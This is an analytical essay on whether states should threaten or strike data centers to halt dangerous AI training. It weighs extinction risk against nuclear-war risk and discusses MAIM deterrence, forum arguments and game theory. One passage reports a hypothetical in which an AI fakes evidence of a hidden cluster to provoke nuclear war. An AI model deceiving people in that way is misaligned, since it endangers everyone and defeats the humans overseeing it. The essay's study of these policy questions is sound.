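Let *p* be the chance that the training run ends in extinction, and *s* the share of that risk that a strike would remove. The strike then lowers the chance of extinction by *p* × *s*. Let *q* be the amount by which the strike raises the chance of nuclear war, and *h* the harm of such a war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. The added risk of war is then as bad as a *q* × *h* chance of extinction. On this reasoning, a government should strike if *p* × *s* is greater than *q* × *h*.

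The last column of the table gives the most that the strike could add to the chance of nuclear war and still be worthwhile, which is *p* × *s* divided by *h*.

| Case | *p* | *s* | *q* | *h* | *p* × *s* | *q* × *h* | Strike? | Largest acceptable *q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction very likely, strike fairly effective | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Yes | 90% |
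| Extinction unlikely, strike not very effective | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.1 | No | 1% |
| The same, but counting future generations | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 | Yes | 50% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. In the first case, a government that nearly shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger would strike even if doing so would probably cause nuclear war. His position follows quite directly from his premises, though critics who give *p* a much lower value sometimes treat it as madness.

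In the second case, a 5% chance of extinction is still horrifying, but the strike's expected harm is twenty times the harm it would be expected to prevent. A higher *p* would not reverse the result. Even if extinction were certain without the strike, the two harms would only be equal, because the strike removes just a tenth of the danger.

The third case uses the same forecasts about AI and war as the second. Only *h* differs, because the third case also counts the lives of everyone who might have been born later if humanity had not gone extinct. Two officials could therefore agree on every factual question and still disagree about whether to risk a nuclear war.

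The comparison leaves out the people a strike would kill directly, any conventional war that followed, and the chance of bombing the wrong building. In the earlier example of a thousand data centers, a site flagged by analysts had less than a 5% chance of being the one with forbidden training. That would reduce the 0.9 in the first case to about 0.045, and *p* × *s* to about 0.02. Because this is less than the strike's expected harm of 0.05, the strike would not be worthwhile even for someone as worried as Yudkowsky.

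### How likely the run is to end in extinction

Experts disagree widely about the risk from AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is not an estimate of *p*, because an AI can seek power without being able to kill everyone. The paper also quotes Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

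Uncertainty does not by itself make *p* small. A government that gave equal weight to advisers who said 90% and advisers who said 5% would estimate *p* at 47.5%. With the other figures unchanged from the first case, it would still strike.

A more serious problem is that most published estimates are about AI development as a whole, while a strike would stop one training run. The pseudonymous writer titotal argued against Yudkowsky's proposal in a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, and in a reply under it called the chance of any individual cluster causing the apocalypse minuscule. If AI as a whole has a 10% chance of causing extinction, spread evenly over a hundred large runs, each run has about a 0.1% chance. With *h* at 0.5, a strike that removed half of that risk would be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.1 percentage points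 to the chance of nuclear war.

Some training runs are probably riskier than others. A state that ignored every warning might also be careless about safety, and a run in which AI systems were already designing their successors would be more dangerous than most. A defender of strikes could also argue that more than a single run is at stake, because one unpunished violation might end a moratorium. In that case *p* could stand for the total risk from AI, but *s* would have to be the share of that total risk that the strike removes. Destroying a building might stop one run completely but hardly change the total risk, so using *p* for all AI development with *s* for a single run would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

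titotal also argued that *p* depends on what governments do. A world in which most countries feared AI enough to risk nuclear war could spend billions or trillions on making it safe, and could cut an uncooperative country off from chips and the internet. Most people's estimate of the danger would be lower in that world than it is today. A forum user called RobertM replied that nobody was proposing to start with bombs, and that the milder measures would work partly because force remained available if they failed. Both points seem right. An estimate of *p* made in today's conditions would be too high for a world that had taken all these precautions, though the country that had refused to join in them could still be dangerous.

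### How much of the risk a strike would remove

A strike may only postpone the run, as Wildeford and Delaney argued about sabotage. If the same run took place two years later and was just as dangerous, the strike would have helped only if people had used those two years to avoid the danger. If there were a 20% chance that in that time researchers learned to control such a system or governments agreed on a halt that held, *s* would be 0.2. That would be enough for a strike in the first case but not in the second.

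Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI program. They think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and note that the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. A strike has better prospects against a small country under an embargo, which could not easily replace its chips. How much a strike achieves therefore depends largely on export controls and other nonviolent measures.

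Whether stopping a run is worth the risk also depends on whether the attacker goes on to finish a similar project itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a catastrophe could come long after the first AGI, if people misuse AI or gradually hand it too much power. A government that stopped one run would still face those risks.

A strike could even raise the risk of extinction. titotal expects a threatened country to speed up its AI research and cut back on safety, and a bombed country might do the same. If it did, the strike would be a mistake no matter how small the chance of nuclear war was.

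The comparison also assumes that the danger is extinction. A government that mainly feared domination by a rival would need to replace *p* with the chance of being dominated, and compare the harm of domination with that of nuclear war. Countries would probably judge this differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that leaders who see a conflict as a fight for survival may prefer a 10% chance of human extinction to a 99% chance of losing a war. Such leaders might risk nuclear war even when the risk isn't worth taking for humanity as a whole.

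### How much a strike would add to the risk of nuclear war

No state has bombed another to stop a training run, so there are no data for estimating *q*. The available figures come from different situations. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on what people could eat after a catastrophe, cites two models that estimate the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

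The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days. At 1% a year, the chance of nuclear war in an ordinary thirteen days is about 0.04%, so Kennedy's estimate was roughly a thousand times higher. His figure was a guess, and the peaceful outcome neither confirms nor refutes it. Even during that crisis, neither side bombed the other's territory. An airstrike on a Russian or Chinese data center would go further, which is a reason to fear a high *q*. But governments that are attacked usually have many ways to retaliate without nuclear weapons, and strong reasons to prefer them.

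Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, most likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. If so, strikes on nuclear powers are most likely in a crisis in which both governments are already frightened and have little time to think. Rendall and colleagues also expect an AI race to make such crises more dangerous, because it would encourage states to automate military decisions and because hidden cyberattacks could leave a government overconfident and unaware that its forces were already compromised.

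*q* also depends on the target. It would be close to zero for a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, higher for North Korea, and probably highest for Russia or China. This is why titotal compares two treaties that differ only in whether they allow strikes on nuclear-armed states. The treaties lead to different outcomes only if a nuclear-armed state builds a forbidden cluster and every other measure has failed. That is also when a strike would be most likely to cause a nuclear war, so saying that members would seldom use the clause allowing such strikes is a poor defense of it.

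titotal allowed for one exception. If an AI trained in a cluster about the size of GPT-4's had already killed millions of people, both sides might regard large clusters as a kind of super-nuclear weapon. The government under attack would then understand why others were afraid, and might share their fear. The same strike could therefore be less likely to start a nuclear war after a disaster than before one, though by then it might come too late to matter.

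Someone might also start a nuclear war on purpose. titotal imagined an AI that wanted to destroy humanity and planted false evidence of a hidden cluster in Russia, much as false claims about weapons preceded the invasion of Iraq. Two forum users found this implausible. Daniel_Eth doubted that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would need a nuclear war, and RobertM pointed out that the war would damage the AI too. These are good objections if the AI is a superintelligence, but a much weaker AI or a human forger could also fake evidence of a cluster, and a low standard of evidence would make the deception easier.

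### How bad a nuclear war would be

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from famine. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could end humanity, contrasts two groups' predictions of how severe the effects would be. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Reisner and colleagues predict that less soot would form and spread, so the effects would be less severe.

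Xia and colleagues' largest scenario has 4,400 nuclear explosions over cities, which kill 360 million people directly and produce 150 million tonnes of soot. By the end of the second year, about 5.3 billion more people have no food. Together, these people make up about 85% of the 6.7 billion in the model, so *h* would be about 0.85 if only people now alive counted. If the soot had no effect, the direct deaths would make *h* about 0.05. In the smallest scenario, with 100 explosions over cities in India and Pakistan, 27 million people die directly and 255 million starve, about 4% of the total. The 0.5 used in the first two cases above is therefore well within the range, but so are much lower figures.

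The famine estimates depend on how people would respond. For these figures, Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat half of the crops now fed to animals. They found that there would be enough food for everyone, even after a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot, if people ate all of those crops, households wasted nothing and food were shared equally worldwide. Governments that had just fought a nuclear war would be unlikely to share food equally.

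The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by the US Congress, did not settle the dispute. Its committee ran no models and concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step, from the number of weapons used to the fires, the soot, the weather and society's reaction. The committee described a large exchange as one of about 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia and colleagues' largest scenario, and thought states were more likely to use around half of their arsenals than all of them. Fallout, which could also kill people, was outside the committee's remit.

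*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests influence their judgment, because severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike self-destructive. That would be a reason to check their work carefully, but it would not settle how much soot a burning city produces. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

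The argument's third premise depends on there being survivors, and there probably would be some. *Extinction of the human species* describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly. Researchers have also studied how survivors could feed themselves. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks for balanced diets after a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot, and *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could use frost-resistant crops to feed itself if all its trade stopped. Such plans would need industry, energy and some degree of public order. It is much less certain that survivors would rebuild a civilization like the present one than that some people would survive.

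The case for a very low *h* comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit* recounts that, at the end of *Reasons and Persons*, he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was far greater, because the 1% who survived might rebuild, whereas extinction would end human history. In a separate paper on population ethics, Rendall cites an estimate that complete extinction would be "something like a million times worse".

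Such a ratio comes from adding up all the lives that might one day exist, and some people who care about future people would reject it. *Parfit's Puzzle* (Kitcher, 2000) explains that simple addition would rank a world of ten billion excellent lives below one with a vastly larger number of much worse lives, which few people believe. Someone could give future generations enough weight to think extinction far worse than the death of everyone now alive, without letting their numbers outweigh every other consideration.

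A nuclear war would also affect future generations, so they count on both sides of the comparison. McMahan (1986) made this point about nuclear deterrence. He thought it too narrow for Americans to ask whether they would be better off "red or dead", because this ignored people in other countries and, above all, people not yet born. If there is a 1% chance that the survivors of a nuclear war never recover, the war has a 1% chance of destroying nearly as much of the future as extinction would, so *h* cannot be much lower than 0.01, the figure in the third case. To justify an *h* of one in a million, a government would have to be almost certain of recovery.

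The world that recovered from a nuclear war might also be worse. A reply to the forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that a war between NATO and Russia could leave China dominant before powerful AI arrived, which the writer thinks would noticeably raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Others may judge Chinese dominance differently, but a war that destroyed the countries most cautious about AI could make later AI more dangerous.

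### Objections to the calculation itself

Some critics would reject the comparison whatever the figures. A strike kills people known to be there, such as technicians and guards, to prevent deaths that may never occur. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and comparing death tolls leaves out that difference.

titotal's example is a small country such as Uganda that builds an AI to find a cure for a local disease. Foreign governments whose treaty it never signed order it to stop, and bomb it when it refuses. The arithmetic favors this strike more than almost any other, because the risk of nuclear war is negligible. Even if one adds the victims of the strike and counts only people now alive, killing a hundred people would be worthwhile to remove a one-in-80-million chance of extinction. Governments restrict people on the basis of small risks, for example by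 quarantining travelers who may be infectious, but they do not normally kill them.

RobertM replied that in a world with such a treaty, most people would consider advanced AI research immoral, and that an innocent country determined to build a forbidden data center was too unlikely to matter. Another user, Larks, argued that every law ultimately relies on violence. David Mathers answered, correctly, that this argument would justify state violence against any threat. Even if states may sometimes use force, a small chance of a very large harm may not be a good enough reason to use it.

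Daniel_Eth thought governments could rightly use force against a dangerous project, even in a country outside the treaty, once everything else had failed. But he acknowledged that governments have used false claims about weapons as a pretext for immoral wars. UriKatz, writing under the same post, favored a treaty that ruled out starting a nuclear war over AI under any circumstances but still relied on its other means of enforcement. That would protect against the worst outcome of a strike, but MIRI would object that any nuclear-armed state could then ignore the treaty.

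A further objection is that people should distrust this kind of argument when one of the numbers is extreme. Suppose *h* were one in a million. The argument would then favor a strike that removed 1% of a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, even if the strike made a nuclear war that killed 99% of humanity certain, because it would remove ten times as much extinction risk as it added. Few people would accept that conclusion, and they would have good reason to doubt the premises before acting on it. No one can estimate the danger of a training run to one part in a hundred thousand, so a small error in *p* could decide whether billions of people died.

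Great confidence deserves suspicion too. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper about deterrence between civilizations on different planets, reports that some American strategists in the early Cold War thought nuclear war with the Soviet Union was almost certain eventually. Since Soviet weapons were becoming more destructive, they concluded that the United States should start the war while it could still win. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke such a war. Another study dismissed anyone who urged restraint as a "pseudo-moralist".

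The paper concludes that "mathematically, the logic was sound". If a war has some fixed chance of occurring each year, it will almost certainly occur eventually. But at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it from 1954 to 2026 was nearly half, and the world did avoid it. The strategists would have exchanged a possible war for a certain one. They also gave too little weight to what people might do with the extra time, during which countries signed arms control treaties and the Soviet Union collapsed. Someone who is sure that a training run will kill everyone may be making a similar mistake, although a strike on a data center would only risk a war, not guarantee one as the strategists' plan did.

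Perkins, another user of the forum, warned that intense belief in extinction from AI would lead to terrorist attacks on data centers or on people who work in AI. The comparison doesn't depend on who makes it. A frightened individual can set *p* at 0.9 as easily as a president can, and the chance that one person's attack would lead to nuclear war is close to zero. Yudkowsky answered that private attacks would achieve nothing, which implies that *s* is also close to zero, but an attacker may not believe that.

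Governments can also use this reasoning against one another. titotal asked readers to imagine Xi Jinping declaring that AI endangered humanity and threatening to bomb data centers in Silicon Valley unless the United States shut down OpenAI within six months. If Chinese officials sincerely believed that *p* was 0.9, the arithmetic would support them just as it supports Yudkowsky. Most Americans would presumably think that China had no right to act on its own estimate. To be consistent, they would have to say the same about an American strike on China, unless something besides the estimate justified it, such as evidence both countries accepted or a rule both had agreed to.

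RobertM compared a state that trains a dangerous AI to someone who makes other people play Russian roulette. He argued that if the consensus was that superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone, other countries would be entitled to stop anyone preparing to build it, even if the builder hoped for some real benefit. This is a strong argument against the builder, because people who never agreed to the project would share its risk.

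But the people who order a strike also impose a risk on others without their agreement. In the second case above, the strike lowers the run's chance of causing extinction from 5% to 4.5% but adds a 20% chance of nuclear war. In Xia and colleagues' largest scenario, nearly fifteen times as many people starve as die in the explosions, and many of them live in countries that had no part in the war. Those people would have good reason to object to both the strike and the training run. In the first case, where the strike cuts the chance of extinction from 90% to 45%, they would have good reason to support it, but they would have to trust estimates from the governments doing the bombing.

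## Whether threats prevent conflict or provoke it

A government that threatens a strike hopes never to carry it out. If the threat works, nobody trains the forbidden model, so there is no strike and no risk that one would lead to nuclear war. Shapira relied on this reasoning when he defended strictly enforced treaties. A threat can therefore be worth making even if the strike would do more harm than good.

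For the same reason, the threat can be hard to believe. Suppose a strike would carry a 20% chance of war, and the government thinks stopping one training run is not worth that risk. Once a rival has started building, the threat has failed, and the government only has to decide whether to take the risk. A rival that expects the government not to strike has little reason to obey.

### What the target has to believe

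A threat will keep a state from training a model above some limit only if its leaders know the limit, expect others to notice a breach and attack in response, and trust them not to attack if the state complies. The leaders must also fear the penalty more than they want the model, and MAIM has trouble meeting this last condition.

*Refining MAIM*, which MIRI published as one researcher's opinion and not the institute's, lists seven conditions for deterrence. They cover the first three of these beliefs and the size of the penalty. They also require that a state cannot get the dangerous result without crossing the line, and that its leaders weigh gains against losses. The list does not require a state to trust that it will be safe if it complies, although the essay recommends research on combining threats with assurances.

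An ambassador could easily explain the limit to a small state without nuclear weapons by stating it as a number of chips. Other states would probably notice 20,000 smuggled chips but not a few hundred. The threat would be easy to believe, since the attackers would risk little. The main weakness is that the small state might not trust that obeying would keep it safe. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor although Iraq had accepted inspections, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites while negotiations were continuing. The small state's leaders might conclude from these cases that a weapon would protect them better than obedience would.

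All four beliefs are doubtful when the rival is a nuclear-armed great power. The limit most often proposed for such rivals, full automation of AI research, is vague, and a country could hide a forbidden project among many data centers that do ordinary work. The threat is also less believable. In a paper collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can counter any coercion on a sufficiently important matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. He was asking what a country with AGI could force others to do, but his argument applies equally to a threat against data centers. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might mistake a serious one for a bluff.

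Trust between great powers is harder still. If China stopped its most advanced projects because of an American threat, it would have to trust the United States not to use its lead against it. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it no longer had to fear anyone. He mentions that the rules for American AI models could forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a model without this safeguard, but he doubts that Washington would accept such tight limits. He is more hopeful about a deal in which both countries slow down, because if China were frightened enough to attack American projects, it would probably also agree to restrict its own.

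North Korea falls between these cases. It is small and poor, and others could easily tell it what the limit was, but it has nuclear weapons. Fearon uses it as his example of a country that would be hard to coerce even for a state with a vastly superior arms industry. The threat against North Korea in Yudkowsky's 2026 essay would therefore be clear but not necessarily believable.

### An example with numbers

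Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state will start a forbidden project if nobody threatens it. If it defies a threat, there is an 80% chance that the other side strikes, and a strike has a 20% chance of leading to war. The overall chance that a strike happens and leads to war is therefore 0.16 times the chance of defiance. The table assumes that a strike always stops the project.

| Policy | Chance that the state starts the project | Chance that a strike leads to war | Chance that the state finishes the project |
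| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threat and no strike | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| No threat, but a strike is as likely as in the rows below | 50% | 8% | 10% |
| A threat that changes many minds | 10% | 1.6% | 2% |
| A threat that changes few minds | 40% | 6.4% | 8% |

A threat that cuts defiance to 10% and one that cuts it only to 40% are about equally good at preventing the finished project, but the second carries four times the risk of war. With the first threat, most of the prevention comes from deterrence. The second is closer to a plan for a strike than to a deterrent, because the attackers have to bomb in 32% of cases.

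The first row understates the danger of restraint, because war could also start without a threat. A frightened rival might attack at the last moment, or the state that finished the project might use it to start a war. Let *w* be the chance that a finished project leads to war in some such way. Without a threat, the chance of war is 0.5*w*. With the more effective threat, it is 0.016 + 0.02*w*, which is lower if *w* is above about 3%. With the less effective one, it is 0.064 + 0.08*w*, which is lower only if *w* is above about 15%. Someone who thinks a finished superintelligence would very likely lead to war should therefore favor even a weak threat, while someone who doubts it should favor a threat only if it would persuade nearly everyone.

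The threat may also provoke a war before anyone defies it, for example if the target attacks first. If this adds two percentage points to the risk, *w* has to be above 7.5% for the more effective threat and above 20% for the less effective one.

The other figures depend on the target. For a small state, the chance that a strike leads to war might be 2% instead of 20%, so a threat that cut defiance to 10% would carry a risk of war of only 0.16%. For a great power, the chance might be 50%, so the attacker would hesitate, and the target would know it. If the chance of a strike fell to 30% and defiance only to 45%, the risk of war would be nearly 7%, and the target would still finish the project in almost a third of cases. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a policy that makes sense against a small state may be a poor one against Russia or China.

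### What to compare a threat with

Critics at RAND called threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the project better than the threat. They think other states could see a bid for total dominance as an act of war, and the threat as an attempt to preserve some balance of power. They also argue that the dangers critics attribute to MAIM, such as attacks based on poor intelligence, come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program might start a preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

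In their view, states would be tempted to attack one another's projects in any case, and clear rules would make the attacks less likely and more orderly. In effect, they compare a threat with the second row of the table, in which states attack without warning. Against that baseline, even a threat that changes few minds reduces the risk of war, from 8% to 6.4%. Many critics have in mind something like the first row, in which states would probably not attack at all. In that case, the threat adds a new danger, and only a high *w* can justify it. The dispute is therefore largely about what states would do without threats.

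There is little evidence on whether threats prevent conflict or provoke it. In an essay, MIRI asks why no government has gone beyond export restrictions to threaten or sabotage foreign AI projects, and leaves the question for further research. Governments may not yet believe that superintelligence is close, in which case the lack of threats and sabotage so far is weak evidence either way.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think both racing and deterrence raise the risk of nuclear war. A race would push states to build autonomous weapons and to use AI to find one another's nuclear forces. It would also leave less time to calm a crisis or negotiate. If deterrence came to depend on missiles, a government might fire at a data center because it wrongly believed the most advanced training run was there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine which risk is higher.

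Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A government that sees AI as an ordinary industry will not expect anyone to bomb it. That government might cross a line without realizing it and mistake the response for the start of an unprovoked war. Teaching other governments the theory could reduce this danger, but it might also persuade them that superintelligence is worth racing for.

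In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slowing the race to AGI would make war less likely. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. If she is right, threats that delay AGI could prolong that period. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead. On his view, a delay would help unless the threats that produced it caused a war first.

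### Why a government might race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice between racing and holding back as a game. The table shows one country's payoffs, first as supporters of a race see them and then as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum correct them.

| What the country does | The rival holds back | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, in the supporters' view | 4 | 2 |
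| Races, after the corrections | 3 | 1 |

The supporters see a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to both countries racing, because a race makes catastrophes more likely, and a lower payoff to racing alone, because a lead in AI may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the better choice whatever the rival does.

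That is correct in the strict sense, but even with their figures racing is never worse than holding back. If the rival races with probability *r*, holding back is worth 3(1 − *r*) on average and racing is worth *r* more, so a government with any doubt about its rival still has a reason to race.

A threat could remove that reason to race. If *r* is 20%, an expected penalty for racing of slightly more than 0.2 makes holding back the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the exact size of the penalty means little. But the calculation suggests that a mild threat may be enough between countries that mostly trust each other, while suspicious countries need a severe one. A threat can also backfire. If Chinese leaders took an American threat as a sign that the United States meant to race alone, their estimate of *r* would rise, and racing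 would look better to them.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, are more optimistic, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. With the corrected payoffs, however, a country that is sure its rival will hold back does equally well by racing or holding back. Restraint would be clearly better only if racing alone were worth less than 3, for instance because the leader might lose control of its own system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both race could be below 0, and a country would never do worse by holding back. A government that believed this would stop without being threatened, which is one reason persuading governments of the danger might achieve more than threatening them.

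### Delaney's estimate

Delaney estimated how likely MAIM is to work if the United States leads and China feels threatened. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gave about a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. If that happened, he gave about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work.

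He doubts the first claim partly because China might not expect superintelligence even if it saw every technical step toward it. He expects Chinese spies to follow American AI companies closely, but influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

On the second claim, he finds the strategic case for attacking strong but thinks a government might not bring itself to do something so unprecedented. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, attacking data centers would seem much less outlandish.

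On the third, Delaney thinks most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. But politicians who wanted to confront China might prevail, and backing down could look weak. He suggests that the United States could save face by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns.

His figures also imply about a 17% chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Not every such case would end in war, since American companies might continue in better-protected data centers. Still, China would attack and fail to make the United States stop in about two cases for every three in which MAIM works. An argument for MAIM that relies on the 25% should count those cases too.

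Delaney's 25% estimate is also of little use for judging the best kind of threat, one that nobody has to carry out. His second claim is true only if China attacks, so the estimate mostly covers sabotage followed by a concession. He notes that if American leaders expected China to attack and expected to give in, they might do best not to race, at least not visibly. That would be a success for deterrence, but his second claim excludes it.

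Delaney does not think people should necessarily support MAIM, even if it were likely to work. He compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that MAIM causes, a long slowdown that both countries accept, and an American race that China does not disrupt. Someone who thinks researchers are unlikely to learn to control superintelligence without a long pause may accept some strikes and some risk of escalation to get one. Someone who is more confident about control, or more afraid of nuclear war, may prefer the American race. People who prefer the race might also want the United States to threaten retaliation for sabotage. But if China were committed to sabotage and the United States to retaliation, neither threat would prevent conflict.

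### How MIRI would change the threat

The essay from MIRI distinguishes *deterrence by denial*, which persuades a state that its project will fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which persuades it that the penalties would outweigh the benefits even if the project succeeded. For example, arming an ally against invasion is denial, while threatening the invader with sanctions is punishment. Denial is usually more stable because it gives the other side less to fear if it stays within the limits, but it may not deter a state unless failure is almost guaranteed.

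Like Wildeford and Delaney, MIRI's researcher doubts that sabotage can guarantee a halt to AI development, since developers can replace a corrupted model with an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet attack on Iran is widely considered a success, but it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. In crisis simulations, people playing the American and Chinese governments have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides usually continued at a slower pace. The researcher had not yet seen even missile strikes halt AI development in these games, though the sample is small and the players are not real governments.

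If sabotage only delays a project, deterrence has to rely on punishment, which carries a greater danger of war. Leaders who dislike risk might give in to a weaker threat, even if going ahead had the higher expected value. But if they thought losing the race would mean the end of their state, they might take risks they would normally refuse.

The essay also argues that the original MAIM paper's reasoning is circular. In the paper, the threat of attack is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But if nobody can tell without inspections whether a rival has crossed the line, the threat is not believable until inspections are in place. A government could instead threaten to attack something easier to see until its rival let inspectors in, but the rival would probably regard that as blackmail.

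MIRI's researcher would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Others could monitor these activities and stop them before anyone was close to superintelligence, but this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

An earlier line would help with most of the seven conditions but would make the threat harder to obey. The United States and China already have large data centers, so they would have to give up or restrict what they own. Keeping a government from starting a project is usually easier than making it abandon one in which it has invested hundreds of billions of dollars. The earlier line would be much more practical against a small state that has no such data centers. Great powers would probably have to agree on the line first and then use the threat to protect the agreement.

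### Spoken and unspoken threats

Yudkowsky wants governments to announce that they would destroy a forbidden data center. If they would actually carry out the threat, the table of policies supports his position, because even a threat that rarely deters anyone carries less risk than a strike without warning.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded Gladstone AI, disagree with him about the announcement. Gladstone wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. When Shapira asked whether the government should get bombs ready for data centers that "go rogue", Jeremie Harris replied, "Certain things don't have to be said."

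The brothers do want the government to prepare to enforce a deal. They expect an "AI Chernobyl", and describe one in which 93 million people lose electricity for a month and two million die. They think Trump and Xi would then negotiate directly about slowing AI, and that the United States should have its tools ready beforehand. They call a formal treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. They also say no technology can yet confirm that China has stopped, so they want the preparations to include verification.

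Silence has some practical advantages. China already knows that the United States has bombers and hackers, so pointing this out adds little. A public ultimatum also makes it humiliating for the other side to comply. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a public promise can make a threat more believable, because the leader would look weak for breaking it, but that leaders dislike losing their freedom of action. American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. If a red line is exact, a rival also knows how far it can safely go.

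A vague threat works only if the target can guess what would trigger it. MIRI's essay gives the example of Taiwan, where the United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond to a Chinese invasion. China knows what would count as an invasion, but it could not tell which training run would lead to a strike without being told.

Preparing for a strike secretly is also hard. Even Stokes's advice to hold a scenario exercise drew angry articles in the Chinese press. Unexplained preparations may be worse than a threat, because the other side must guess their purpose and may guess wrong.

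A public threat can also give the threatened country a reason to act first. If it learns that others will bomb its project at a certain stage, it might attack the bombers, prepare to destroy the other side's data centers, or rush to finish before the threat becomes real. It might also hide or protect its projects, which the next section covers. Mueller writes that the forces needed to punish an attack can look like preparations for war. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation, and can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they were about to decisively lose the race to AGI. Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

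Leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than its actual capabilities. Fearon thinks AGI would not let anyone disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which weakens the case for extreme measures to stop a rival from getting it. But if leaders believe the opposite, they may attack anyway. Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military advantages of AGI. A government that publicly threatens to bomb data centers can hardly follow this advice, because it has to explain why stopping an AI system justifies a war.

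Jeremie Harris described a milder form of the same worry to Shapira. He said that in 2020, people at Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety work, told him and his brother not to speak to the US government about AI risk because officials might hear only that AGI was powerful and rush to build it. The brothers spoke to officials anyway, and most of them thought the idea far-fetched but worth worrying about if progress continued. These officials had little power to start a national project, so their response is only weak evidence of how a president would react.

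Mueller's general view is less alarming than some of these examples. Wars between great powers are rare, and leaders usually avoid risks they know are large, so he sees no reason for deterrence to work less well for AI unless leaders come to believe AI has made the world much more dangerous. He expects large attacks to be the easiest to deter and small, deniable ones the hardest. If he is right, a public threat is more likely to provoke sabotage than an invasion, though a small attack can grow into a large one.

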